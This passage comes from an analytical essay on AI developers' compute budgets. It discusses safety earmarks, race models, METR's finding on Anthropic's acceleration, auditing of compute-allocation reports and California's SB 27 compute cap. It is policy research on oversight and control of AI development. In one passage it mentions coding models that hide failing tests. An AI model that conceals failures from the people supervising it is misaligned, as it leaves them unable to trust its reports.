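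| Program | Who decided how to spend the money or compute | Who counted it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | The official who also developed new reactors | A journalist, years later | Some went to the breeder or stayed unspent |
| Genome ethics | The agencies that ran the genome project, with a percentage fixed in law | The agencies, in public budgets | It paid for research, but the results had a weak route into policy |
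| Nanotechnology risks | Each agency separately | GAO and outside scientists | It grew, but about a sixth was doubtful |
| Superintelligence alignment | Managers who also divided compute among OpenAI's other projects | Nobody outside the company | The team apparently got far less than a fifth |

The AEC and OpenAI cases look the most alike. In both, the people who could refuse a safety researcher's request were also responsible for building the technology, and they had another use for the same resources. They could refuse without being hostile to safety. Shaw seems to have believed the existing reactors were safe enough, and a manager who believes that will naturally prefer to spend money on the next reactor.

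Genome officials also ran both the genetics and ethics budgets, yet the ethics program received its money. The fixed percentage in a public budget probably helped, because Congress could compare the two numbers and complain if the ethics share was too low. Taking the ethics money would also have gained the geneticists little, since they already had at least 95 percent of the total. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company could use a chip that the safety team didn't get to train a product the same day.

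The nanotechnology figures suggest that an agency's main job matters too. In 2006 GAO accepted every risk project from the Environmental Protection Agency, and all but $0.1 million of the money reported by the institute that studies workplace safety. It rejected $6.4 million of the $21.1 million reported by the National Science Foundation, which funds science of every kind. The FDA is a partial exception, because it regulates safety but GAO later had doubts about more than a quarter of the money it reported. The FDA also judges whether drugs work, and it counted research on that as safety research.

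For an AI developer, the closest equivalent would be a safety team with its own chips and a leader who doesn't report to the head of model training. That wouldn't guarantee good research, but a manager would at least have to ask before taking the chips back.

Counting the money helped less than one might expect. GAO found the same problem twice, four years apart, because nobody with authority over the agencies had fixed it. Reported spending more than doubled in the meantime. Pressure from Congress may have contributed, but total nanotechnology funding was also growing. The audits were still worth doing, because without them Congress would have had to choose between figures of $68 million and $13 million without knowing why they differed.

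None of these programs noticeably slowed the technology it was meant to study, probably mainly because they were small. The largest share that clearly reached safety or ethics research was about 5 percent, and the only promise of 20 percent was apparently not kept. The four cases are good evidence of how an earmark can go wrong, but not of what would happen if a developer actually moved a quarter of its research budget.

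## What if only one developer moves its budget?

Several companies are close together in AI capabilities, so cutting one company's capabilities budget delays a new capability only if that company would have reached it first. The calculations so far have mostly covered a single developer, without accounting for others that could reach the same capability.

In the weight-theft example, moving five units of compute from capability research to safety research put the defence a week ahead of the attack. If a rival trains an equally capable model on the old schedule, the attack still appears in month 12 and the defence arrives 13 days later. The developer would have got the same result by taking the five units from customers, because competition can remove the delay to the attack but doesn't slow the safety research. The defence protects the rival's model only if the rival hears about it and uses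 it.

### What the developer could lose

A developer that slows down may lose customers to a company with a better model. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes three developers competing for a commercial prize, such as market leadership. Arriving first improves a developer's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A one-month head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a one-year head start by about 2.5.

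On these numbers, a developer loses fairly little by making a moderate shift. If it cuts capability research from 50 to 35 percent of its compute, it reaches the endpoint 2.1 months later. If its two rivals keep their budgets unchanged, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to 30 percent. Cutting capability research to 25 percent lowers that chance to 27 percent.

The real loss could be much larger. Nobody has measured how much a head start is worth, and Gan chose the value that makes three competing developers each put half their compute into capability research. The model also leaves out income earned along the way, so it doesn't count the chips a company can no longer afford once customers leave.

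Researchers may leave too, since those who want to train the largest models may prefer a rival that is still racing. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points to the safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because they thought commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. A developer that moved its budget might be able to hire people like them.

### Why more firms mean less safety

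*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is how fast it could go without precautions, which slow it down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that a disaster leaves every team with nothing, whichever team caused it. A team can still improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety, which encourages the others to skimp too.

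Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams, or more hostility between them, can make a disaster more likely, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. If skill matters a lot, the best team can take precautions and still win. Surprisingly, they also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

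A contest much simpler than theirs is enough to show why. Suppose n firms have equal budgets, and each spends a share x on speed and 1 − x on safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of everyone's spending on speed, and a winner's AI is safe with probability 1 − x. Each firm maximizes its chance of winning with a safe AI:

x / (x + Y) × (1 − x)

where Y is what its rivals spend on speed. A little more speed raises the first factor in proportion to 1/x − 1/(x + Y) and lowers the second in proportion to 1/(1 − x). The firm stops when the two are equal. If all firms choose the same share, then x + Y = nx, and the condition becomes

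(1/x) × (1 − 1/n) = 1/(1 − x)

which gives a safety share of

1 − x = n / (2n − 1)

Two firms would each spend 67 percent on safety, three would each spend 60 percent and five about 56 percent. The fall in this share as firms are added matters more than the levels, which are far above what real companies spend because these hypothetical firms don't mind waiting. A firm that already does half of the racing gains little by speeding up, since it is partly competing with its own spending, while a firm that does a fifth takes most of its gain from others.

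Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms above which firms race to build AGI even though they expect success to leave them worse off. With fewer firms, building AGI has a positive expected payoff for a firm. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

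*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* goes further and argues that the shared catastrophe cancels out of the conditions that determine when each competitor moves. That seems too strong for a race between a few large companies. A firm that runs one of three frontier projects can lower the total danger by being careful with its own, even if it can't affect the other two.

### One careful developer out of three

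Gan assumes exactly this. Each of N developers causes one Nth of the total hazard, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all of them. Let V be the value of a month, meaning the fall in total hazard if the whole industry arrives one month later. A developer that slows down alone gets only V/N of this. In return it waits longer for its profits, which costs r, and it loses some of its chance at the prize, which costs κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying everything by N, the developer accepts another month of delay only if

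V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ is the advantage from a month's head start (0.075) and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). With three developers the right side is about 8.3 percent a month. If one rule bound all of them, nobody would gain or lose a place in the race, and it would be worth slowing down for any V above 0.25 percent.

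In the model's equilibrium, each developer puts a larger share of its compute into capability research when there are more developers. The share is 11 percent with two developers, 50 percent with three and 95 percent, the model's maximum, with four.

The next table shows what happens when one of the three holds its capability share down and the other two respond.

| Restrained developer's capability share | Each rival's capability share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three did the same |
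|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One developer's restraint achieves between 27 and 30 percent of what the same restraint by every developer would achieve. Its rivals slow down a little, but if the prize were smaller compared with what every surviving firm keeps anyway, they would respond to a small cut by speeding up.

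These figures probably understate what a move to safety research would do, because Gan holds every developer's safety share at 5 percent and gives the freed compute to customers. Nobody learns anything faster, and nobody shares what they learn. A rough correction is to average the total hazards from the earlier comparison of budget splits over three equal developers, treating a rival that uses the findings like a developer that took the 15 points from customers:

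| Who moves 15 points to safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 75% |
| One developer, which keeps its findings private | 67% |
| One developer, whose rivals use all its findings | 49% |
| All three | 45% |

Sharing matters far more than the slowdown. If the developer took the 15 points from serving customers instead and still shared its findings, the chance would be 51 percent, hardly different from 49. The calculation is generous because it assumes that rivals can apply each finding to their own models at once and that their researchers would only have duplicated the work. A defence against stealing weights might transfer easily, but a method for diagnosing why one particular model misbehaves might not.

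It also assumes that the rivals don't change their speed, which is harder to defend.

### Safer technology and bolder rivals

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies the idea to states competing over dangerous technologies. It finds that when competitors hold back from the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer.

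Research that makes a model safer could still increase the risk to the public. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and nobody is willing to release it. Researchers then reduce the chance to 4 percent, and a company decides that this is low enough to release the model. The public now faces a 4 percent risk instead of none. If the company had planned to release the model anyway, the same research would have reduced the risk from 10 to 4 percent.

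The model is about states, but AI companies sometimes hold back too. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold, partly because of a test result on cyber risk. If another developer had published a better defence that week, OpenAI might reasonably have restarted the run sooner, and faster development would then have offset some of the added protection.

Gan's results suggest that this kind of response cancels only part of the gain. If safety research became 1.5 times as productive and the three developers kept their capability share at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 51 percent. But they would raise that share to 78 percent, so the chance would fall only to 59 percent, and about a third of the benefit would be lost. The 49 percent in the table above would therefore more likely be in the fifties.

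Stafford and colleagues find that a weaker competitor usually doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But if the rivals are very hostile and the gap is small, it may cut corners to get ahead. A leader that slows down narrows the gap, which could lead a hostile follower to cut corners.

A funder might try to avoid these problems by backing the most careful developer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) tested this idea with a computer model in which firms divide their spending between safety and performance, and a subsidy makes compute cheaper for one of them. The subsidy often made the race safer when the firm receiving it cared much more about safety than its rivals, but could often make the race more dangerous when that firm cared only somewhat more. One plausible reason is that rivals cut their own safety spending to keep up with the stronger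 competitor, and a slightly more careful firm doesn't add enough safety to make up for those cuts.

Cheaper compute for everyone has no simple effect either. A firm with more chips can do more of both kinds of research, and the outcome depends on which kind it expands and how useful the extra chips are for each. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this makes it more or less dangerous depends on whether the industry has more or fewer firms than a critical number. With few competitors, the extra resources may leave room for more safety work, according to UChicago Harris. So a government that provides cheap compute could do some good if the industry has two or three firms, but could do harm if it has ten.

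### When it pays to move first

The easiest case is a developer that is ahead. If it leads by three months and cuts its capability share from 50 to 35 percent, the 2.1-month delay still leaves it in front. The world then gets the new capability later, and the developer can use that time to study its models. A developer in second place can't delay the capability's arrival, however much it cuts.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the leading developer may choose to slow down alone, without being forced to. The paper models two profit-seeking firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster is possible only while the leading firm's models are ahead of it. In one possible equilibrium, the leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up, while the follower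 keeps racing.

Whether firms behave like this depends on the danger. If the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the two. If it is high, only pacing survives. In between, both are possible, and it matters a great deal what the firms expect of each other. For two firms that are level, with a constant yearly hazard λ whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, pacing together is at least as profitable as racing together if

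λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the maximum speed of development, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If that growth is 10 percent a year and safety moves at half of full speed, the firms are better off pacing when the hazard is at least 5 percent a year. If safety moves at 80 percent of full speed, 2 percent is enough. Either firm might still be tempted to break away, so the condition doesn't guarantee that they will pace.

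In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress helps firms hold back, whereas in Gan's it makes them race harder. Fudenberg and Koh assume that there is a speed at which development carries no risk, and that safety research raises it. Firms that keep to that speed go faster when safety improves, but they stay safe. In Gan's model no speed is completely safe, and more knowledge only makes going fast less dangerous. Gan's assumption seems closer to the problem of losing control of an AI, where nobody can yet say at what point the danger is zero. Fudenberg and Koh's may suit narrower problems, such as whether a model can give useful help with a particular weapon.

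The two approaches also differ on secrecy. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing more about competitors makes the race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build a larger lead before anyone responds. The teams in the older model choose once and can't react to each other. Real developers revise their plans every few months, so the newer result is probably the better guide for them.

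A public commitment can also slow rivals directly. UChicago Harris reports that if one company convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. The simple contest above gives the same result. Without a commitment, each of the two firms spends a third of its budget on speed, and the winner's AI is unsafe a third of the time. If one firm commits to spending 28 percent, the other cuts its share to 32 percent. The winner's AI is then unsafe 30 percent of the time, and the committed firm's chance of winning with a safe AI rises from 33.3 to 33.7 percent.

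If the firm commits to a deeper cut, down to 10 percent, its rival drops to 23 percent and the danger falls to 19 percent, but the firm sacrifices some of its own chance of a safe win, which falls to 27 percent. The rival also has to believe the commitment. If it expects the firm to go back to racing next quarter, it has no reason to slow down.

Followers may have less to copy when a leader slows down. A cut at the leading company also delays followers that rely heavily on its published methods or on studying its products, but not those that make their own discoveries. Copying can only help a follower catch up with the leader, so it is least useful to a company that is already close.

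Finally, a leader can trade what it knows. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. When leadership is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow. The leader could include security findings in such a deal, but withholding a defence until the laggard agrees would leave other people's models exposed.

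### Anthropic's pace during the call to slow down

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an industry slowdown in an essay on 12 September 2026. By then, researchers from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, were already working with the company's internal data. In November they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

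METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the company's internal use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

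The main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thought this could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

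METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

The pattern could also be partly a one-time jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fits quite well. That would still be a substantial acceleration, but less than a doubling.

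Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and reveal which of them depended on redacted material. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the missing parts include the analysis of what might hold back further acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but readers can't verify that.

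Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid speeding up other AI developers. A company that wanted to hide embarrassing facts might say the same. But if that is the real reason, Anthropic thinks its rivals could learn a lot from its methods. This is some evidence that followers would slow down if a leader did, at least to the extent that they can find out what the leader is doing.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

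The estimate measures how fast Anthropic's models improved, not how the company divided its budget, so the doubling doesn't prove that Anthropic moved money away from safety. If AI makes each capability researcher more productive, progress speeds up even while safety's share of the budget stays the same or rises. The same tools may also have sped up safety research, but the benchmark index wouldn't show it.

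The timing doesn't prove hypocrisy either. METR's data collection ended less than seven weeks after Amodei's essay, so most of the models METR measured must have come from decisions made before the essay. Amodei was also asking the whole industry to slow down. In the race models, a firm can sincerely prefer a slower race and still match its rivals' pace. In UChicago Harris's account, Bueno de Mesquita makes the related point that companies may want common rules because these would relieve the pressure to give up safety.

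Still, the acceleration makes a unilateral shift look easier than it did a year ago. If Anthropic's capability research is now twice as productive, then, assuming square-root returns to compute, the company could improve its models as fast as it did in 2025 with a quarter of the compute and move the rest to safety research. But it would lose ground to any rival whose research had sped up just as much because of AI.

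## Can outsiders check that the budget has moved?

A developer that publicly commits to slowing down may persuade its rivals to slow down too, but only if they believe it. At present, rivals would mostly have to take its word. Anthropic's 6 percent figure for safety research, for instance, is the company's own estimate, and outsiders don't have the records to recalculate it.

The AI Futures Project has proposed verified compute allocation disclosures, in which developers regularly report how they use their chips and an independent auditor checks the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs something like this, because a developer could use unmonitored chips to break almost any rule. Dean and Larsen worked out a detailed version in November 2026, though they say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

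### From chips to a published percentage

The developer first logs every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log shows who owns it, what code and data it uses, which type of chip it runs on and for how long. For a customer's request, the log shows the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the result later feeds into training. The developer also keeps a transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to store one. In that case, an auditor can count the chip time but can't read what the model did.

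The log also links jobs to each other. If an employee asks an AI agent to find a better training method and the agent starts 40 experiments, the links connect those experiments to the agent, so the developer can count the agent's own chip time as capability research too. Without the links, that time might look like ordinary office use.

Next, the developer converts all its chip-hours to hours on one standard chip, such as Nvidia's H100. The conversion rate can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 hours on older chips to serve customers and 400 hours on newer chips for research. If one newer chip counts as two older ones, research takes 44 percent of the total. If it counts as three, research takes 55 percent. A developer could honestly use either rate, because a new chip may be twice as fast at one kind of work and three times as fast at another. Dean and Larsen want developers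 to publish their rates, which would let readers see whether a fall in the research share came from a change in the rate.

The developer then classifies the jobs, using both AI and human judgment. Dean and Larsen define capability research broadly. It covers experiments with algorithms, preparing training data, training stronger models, and running existing models to help with any of these, even when the work also improves safety. Taken literally, this definition would cover a lot of safety research, because understanding a model better often makes it more useful. However, their category for other research allows "minimal" benefits to capabilities, so someone still has to decide what counts as minimal. They admit that a precise definition is hard to write, but think the exact line matters little as long as no permitted research can improve capabilities much.

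Finally, the developer publishes the split. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, for example, 64 percent goes to capability research. A real report would also explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.

Dean and Larsen suggest that developers first include the report in the safety framework that a California law, SB 53, already requires them to publish. Later, they say, the report should move to financial filings or somewhere else where a false statement has serious consequences. They expect a chief executive who could be liable for the numbers to check them much more carefully.

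### How accurate could an audit be?

According to Lifland, an auditor has to establish that the chips they can see are doing what the developer claims, and that no other chips are doing something else. Good records of each job help with the first, but the second requires a complete inventory of the developer's compute.

Random samples would help to catch jobs in the wrong category. Each report would describe perhaps 30 of the projects that the developer didn't count as capability research, chosen so that bigger projects are more likely to appear. Suppose a tenth of the compute in that category really belongs under capability research, and a careful reader could tell this from the descriptions. The chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions reveals a mistake is

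1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96 percent

If 2 percent of the compute is in the wrong category, the chance of detecting it is 45 percent for one report and 84 percent over three. The test is sensitive, because a tenth of a category that uses 4 percent of all compute is only 0.4 percent of the total. But it relies on honest descriptions, and it cannot detect chips missing from the log.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies a strong reason to distort their figures. They think auditors could use extra measures to keep the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure, but such a system doesn't exist yet. If this means 6 percent of a developer's total compute, the method would be accurate enough for some purposes but useless for others.

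| Reported change, as a share of all compute | Size of the change | Compared with a 6-point error |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent | 46 points | Far larger |
| Other research rises from 4 to 11 percent | 7 points | Slightly larger |
| Safety research rises from 5 to 10 percent | 5 points | Smaller |

The first two rows come from Dean and Larsen's example of a developer before and after pacing, and the third is the shift from Gan's starting split. An auditor could easily confirm the deep cut in capability research, but might not be able to tell from the overall percentages whether a developer had doubled a small safety budget. Examining the safety projects one by one would work better, and is feasible when they use only a tenth of the chips.

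A required amount of safety research is also easier to verify than a cap on capability research, because it is easier for a developer to show that it did the required work than to show that it did no extra capability research anywhere. If a developer reported using 20 percent of its compute for capability research but actually used 26 percent, it would be using 30 percent more compute for that research than it claimed. On Gan's assumptions, its models would improve about 14 percent faster.

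Lifland thinks that monitoring only the largest training runs, though simpler, would slow AI much less, because researchers could keep finding better methods in smaller experiments and then use them all at once in the next large run. In the meantime, other countries could steal the unused methods. So an audit meant to support a real slowdown has to cover thousands of ordinary experiments as well as the few largest runs.

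Outsiders could also look at the models themselves, which should improve more slowly if capability research has fallen by two thirds. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland and colleagues recommend that the government measure AI capabilities, partly with private tests that developers can't prepare for, and adjust the compute rules if progress is too fast. But evidence of a slowdown would arrive slowly and be hard to interpret. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR got a wide range of estimates for how much the company had sped up.

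### One project under two rules

Lifland and colleagues propose a minimum for safety compute that auditors could check without deciding what counts as safety research. They would check that the developer had published all the code and outputs from that compute, with limited exceptions. A developer could count capability research toward the minimum, but it would give its discoveries to competitors, and anyone could see what it had done.

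Suppose researchers want to train a coding model to admit when its program fails a test instead of hiding the failure. The project would use two of the developer's 100 units of compute. It would make the model more honest, which helps people supervise it. It would also make the model a better programmer, which customers would pay for.

| | Strict capability rule | Transparency rule |
|---|---|---|
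| How the two units count | As capability research | Toward the safety minimum, if the developer publishes everything |
| What the auditor has to judge | Whether the work improves capabilities | Whether the published record is complete |
| What the developer gives up | Two units of other capability research, if it is at its cap | A lead over its rivals in this method |
| Main danger | The developer drops a useful safety project | Rivals use the method to build better coding models |

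The strict rule makes this project compete with ordinary model training. If a cap leaves the developer with 20 units for capability research, the project uses a tenth of them. A manager who has to choose between teaching the model to admit its failures and making it fail less often may well choose the second. The rule would also count the whole project against the cap even if only a fifth of its effort helped capabilities. Counting just that fifth would be fairer, but nobody knows how to measure it reliably, and every developer would have a reason to argue for a low number.

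The transparency rule suits this project better. Rivals would learn how to build a better product, but also how to make their models more honest. In the earlier comparison of three competing developers, sharing safety findings reduced the danger far more than slowing down did. Publication also lets outside scientists judge whether anyone learned anything from the work, which they can't tell from an audit of chip-hours. Maynard could recount the US government's nanotechnology research because the government had published summaries of the projects.

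Publishing other work would be a mistake. For example, if researchers find a way to steal a model's weights, publishing the details before engineers fix the problem would help thieves. Such research causes little trouble under the strict rule, because it doesn't improve capabilities and the public would see at most a short description, but it needs one of the exceptions under the transparency rule. The more exceptions that rule has, the more often auditors have to judge the purpose of secret research, which the rule was meant to spare them.

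The threat of helping competitors also works better on a developer with a valuable lead than on one that already publishes most of its methods and so has very little to lose by publishing capability research. A regulator could combine the two rules by counting borderline work as capability research unless the developer publishes it. That would exempt honest-coding projects from the cap, but it would also exempt some capability research.

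### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would impose a compute cap and a reporting requirement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe its provisions in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, so their many criticisms are more persuasive than their praise.

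The cap would limit the percentage of compute that a "very large frontier developer" can use for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. A developer qualifies if it spent more than $1 billion on such work in the past year, counting compute and pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving developers but didn't name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI, Require Monthly* (2026).

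The bill would also impose a waiting period on new models above the same size. After last changing a model's weights, a developer would have to wait before using the model to automate frontier research or using the model's output to improve its own training methods. During the wait, the developer could still train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security work.

The exception for safety work could directly change the order of learning. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and has to wait six months before using it for capability research. Its safety researchers could always use the latest model, while its capability researchers would be one or two models behind. In Gan's baseline, better models speed up only capability research, so a waiting period would push in the opposite direction. But auditors would have to decide whether each job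 on the latest model was safety work, which brings back the problem of borderline projects.

Developers would also publish regular reports on their models' capabilities, their compute allocation, and surveys of how much AI speeds up their employees' work. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes these reports as monthly, with compute use broken down into risk mitigation, research and development, and customers. The public would then have regular figures from several companies, instead of the one week's estimate it now has from Anthropic.

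| Date | What happens, if the bill passes as introduced |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | The cap and waiting period begin |
| July 2027 | California's Office of Emergency Services can limit AI progress in other ways and set a minimum for safety compute |
| 1 October 2028 | Independent verification of the reports becomes mandatory |

So far Becker has only introduced the bill. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026) reports that the legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027. That leaves less than three months before the cap is supposed to begin. Lifland and colleagues say this timeline would be very fast for a legislature but worry that it could still be too late, because they expect AI systems to become superhuman AI researchers at some point in 2027.

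### Blanks, exemptions and a late audit

The bill doesn't yet specify the two numbers that matter most, the percentage for the cap and the length of the waiting period. If a developer uses 66 percent of its compute for capability research, a cap of 70 percent might require no change, while a cap of 20 percent would require it to cut that share by more than two thirds.

A third blank is the percentage of revenue used to set the maximum fine. For each violation, a developer could be fined up to $1 million a day or that percentage of its worldwide annual revenue a day, whichever is greater. A fine of $1 million a day would be about half a percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, which is probably too little to change its plans. If the percentage were 0.1, Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $68 million a day. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, and the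 bill includes no criminal penalties.

Lifland and colleagues are most concerned about the exemption for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Training methods improve quickly, so a new model below this threshold may already be better than the larger, older models that developers could use after waiting several months. If so, a fixed threshold would exempt more capable models every year, so they recommend removing or revising it. They also worry that the $1 billion test will leave out some important developers, and that the cap doesn't cover research at smaller companies even when they use the largest developers' models.

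Another weak point is that the bill counts operations but lets each developer decide how to measure them. Developers with several types of chip have the most freedom to choose a favourable method. Two companies could therefore report the same share while doing quite different amounts of research. A standard method, or at least published conversion rates like those Dean and Larsen want, would make the reports easier to compare.

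Independent evaluators would verify the reports, according to news coverage of the bill, but verification wouldn't be mandatory until 18 months after the cap begins. Lifland and colleagues note that the regulator would also have no auditing power of its own until then. In Gan's baseline, the whole transition takes at most 18 months. If the transition began in April 2027, even a cap that delayed it by a few months would have most of its effect before anyone outside the company had to check the numbers.

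A companion bill, AB 1, might fill part of this gap. According to Newsweek, it would put state-assigned evaluators in charge of independent oversight of large developers and let the state suspend a model's training, use or release in an emergency. The evaluators would mainly judge severe risks rather than count chip-hours, but their access would probably let them notice if a company's compute report were badly wrong.

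### Support and doubts

Supporters argue that developers can't slow down safely on their own. White quotes Becker as saying that competition is "fueling nonstop acceleration that is eclipsing safety checks". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the same press conference that companies know their work could be catastrophic but aren't willing to risk falling behind. The race models support the claim that a common rule can help, but a California law would bind only developers under the state's jurisdiction.

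Several employees of AI companies have also backed the bill. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao at OpenAI, and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind, who hopes that Google will support it. These are personal views, and Nanda's hope suggests that Google hadn't taken a position. Microsoft has called for legal limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities, but that is a general policy, not an endorsement of SB 27.

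Another OpenAI employee, who writes as Roon, supports other parts of the bill but has doubts about capping a fraction of compute. One good reason for doubt is that a fixed fraction allows more compute as the company grows. If a developer cut capability research from 66 to 20 percent of its compute and its total compute kept doubling every six months, capability researchers would have as much compute as before in a little over ten months. The Office of Emergency Services could lower the cap as companies grew, since Focal News reports that it would review the limits every quarter. But companies then couldn't know how much research they would be allowed to do a year later, which would make it harder to plan chip purchases years ahead.

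Mowshowitz endorses SB 27, but a year earlier he wouldn't have, because he feared the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks AI is moving too fast to avoid that risk. He also expects critics to call the bill regulatory capture, meaning a law that protects the companies it is supposed to control. That complaint fits this bill poorly, because the cap and the waiting period apply only to the largest developers, not to their smaller competitors.

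Congress could block California's independent checks, which are due to begin in October 2028. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced it, but if Congress passed it in 2027, the three years would cover the start of those checks.

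## How large should the safety share be?

SB 27 would cap capability research at a percentage its sponsor has left blank. To choose such a percentage, economists would compare what the last unit of compute achieves in capability research and in safety research.

### The value of the last unit

If one more unit of compute would bring benefits worth 3 in capability research and 5 in safety research, moving a unit from capabilities to safety gains 2. Each further move gains less, because safety researchers start with their best ideas while capability teams have to give up better and better projects. The developer should stop moving compute when the last unit is worth the same in capability research, safety research and serving customers.

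The rule concerns the value of the next unit of resources, not the average value of all units. Past safety research may have prevented a great deal of harm even if the safety team has no good use for another thousand chips.

If every use has square-root returns, the rule gives exact shares, as Gan shows. Give capability research, safety research and customers the weights a, b and c, so that the total value is a√x + b√s + c√i. A little more compute is then worth a/(2√x) in capability research and b/(2√s) in safety research. The two are equal when

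s / x = (b / a)²

With weights of 2, 1 and 1, capability research gets two thirds of the compute and the other two areas get one sixth each. Doubling safety's weight from 1 to 2 raises its share to four ninths.

The formula can also be used to infer a developer's weights from its compute split. In Gan's starting split, capability research gets ten times as much compute as safety research, so a developer that used the formula to choose this split must give capability research about 3.2 times the weight of safety research. A developer that chose 25 percent for safety and 5 percent for capability research would give safety 2.2 times the weight of capability research.

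The weight given to safety research depends on how much danger lies ahead and how much researchers learn from each unit of compute, and people disagree widely about both. They disagree even more about the budget, because the formula squares the weights. Someone who thinks safety research is half as productive as another person does would, other things equal, give it a quarter as much compute relative to capability research.

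The weights also depend on who sets the budget. A developer keeps most of the profit from a better model but bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so the safety share that suits the company is probably too low for everyone else.

### What should society spend?

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied the same rule to a whole country. Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and that people pay for safety by consuming less. They should raise s, the share of income they spend on reducing the risk, until

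s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where

- η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent;
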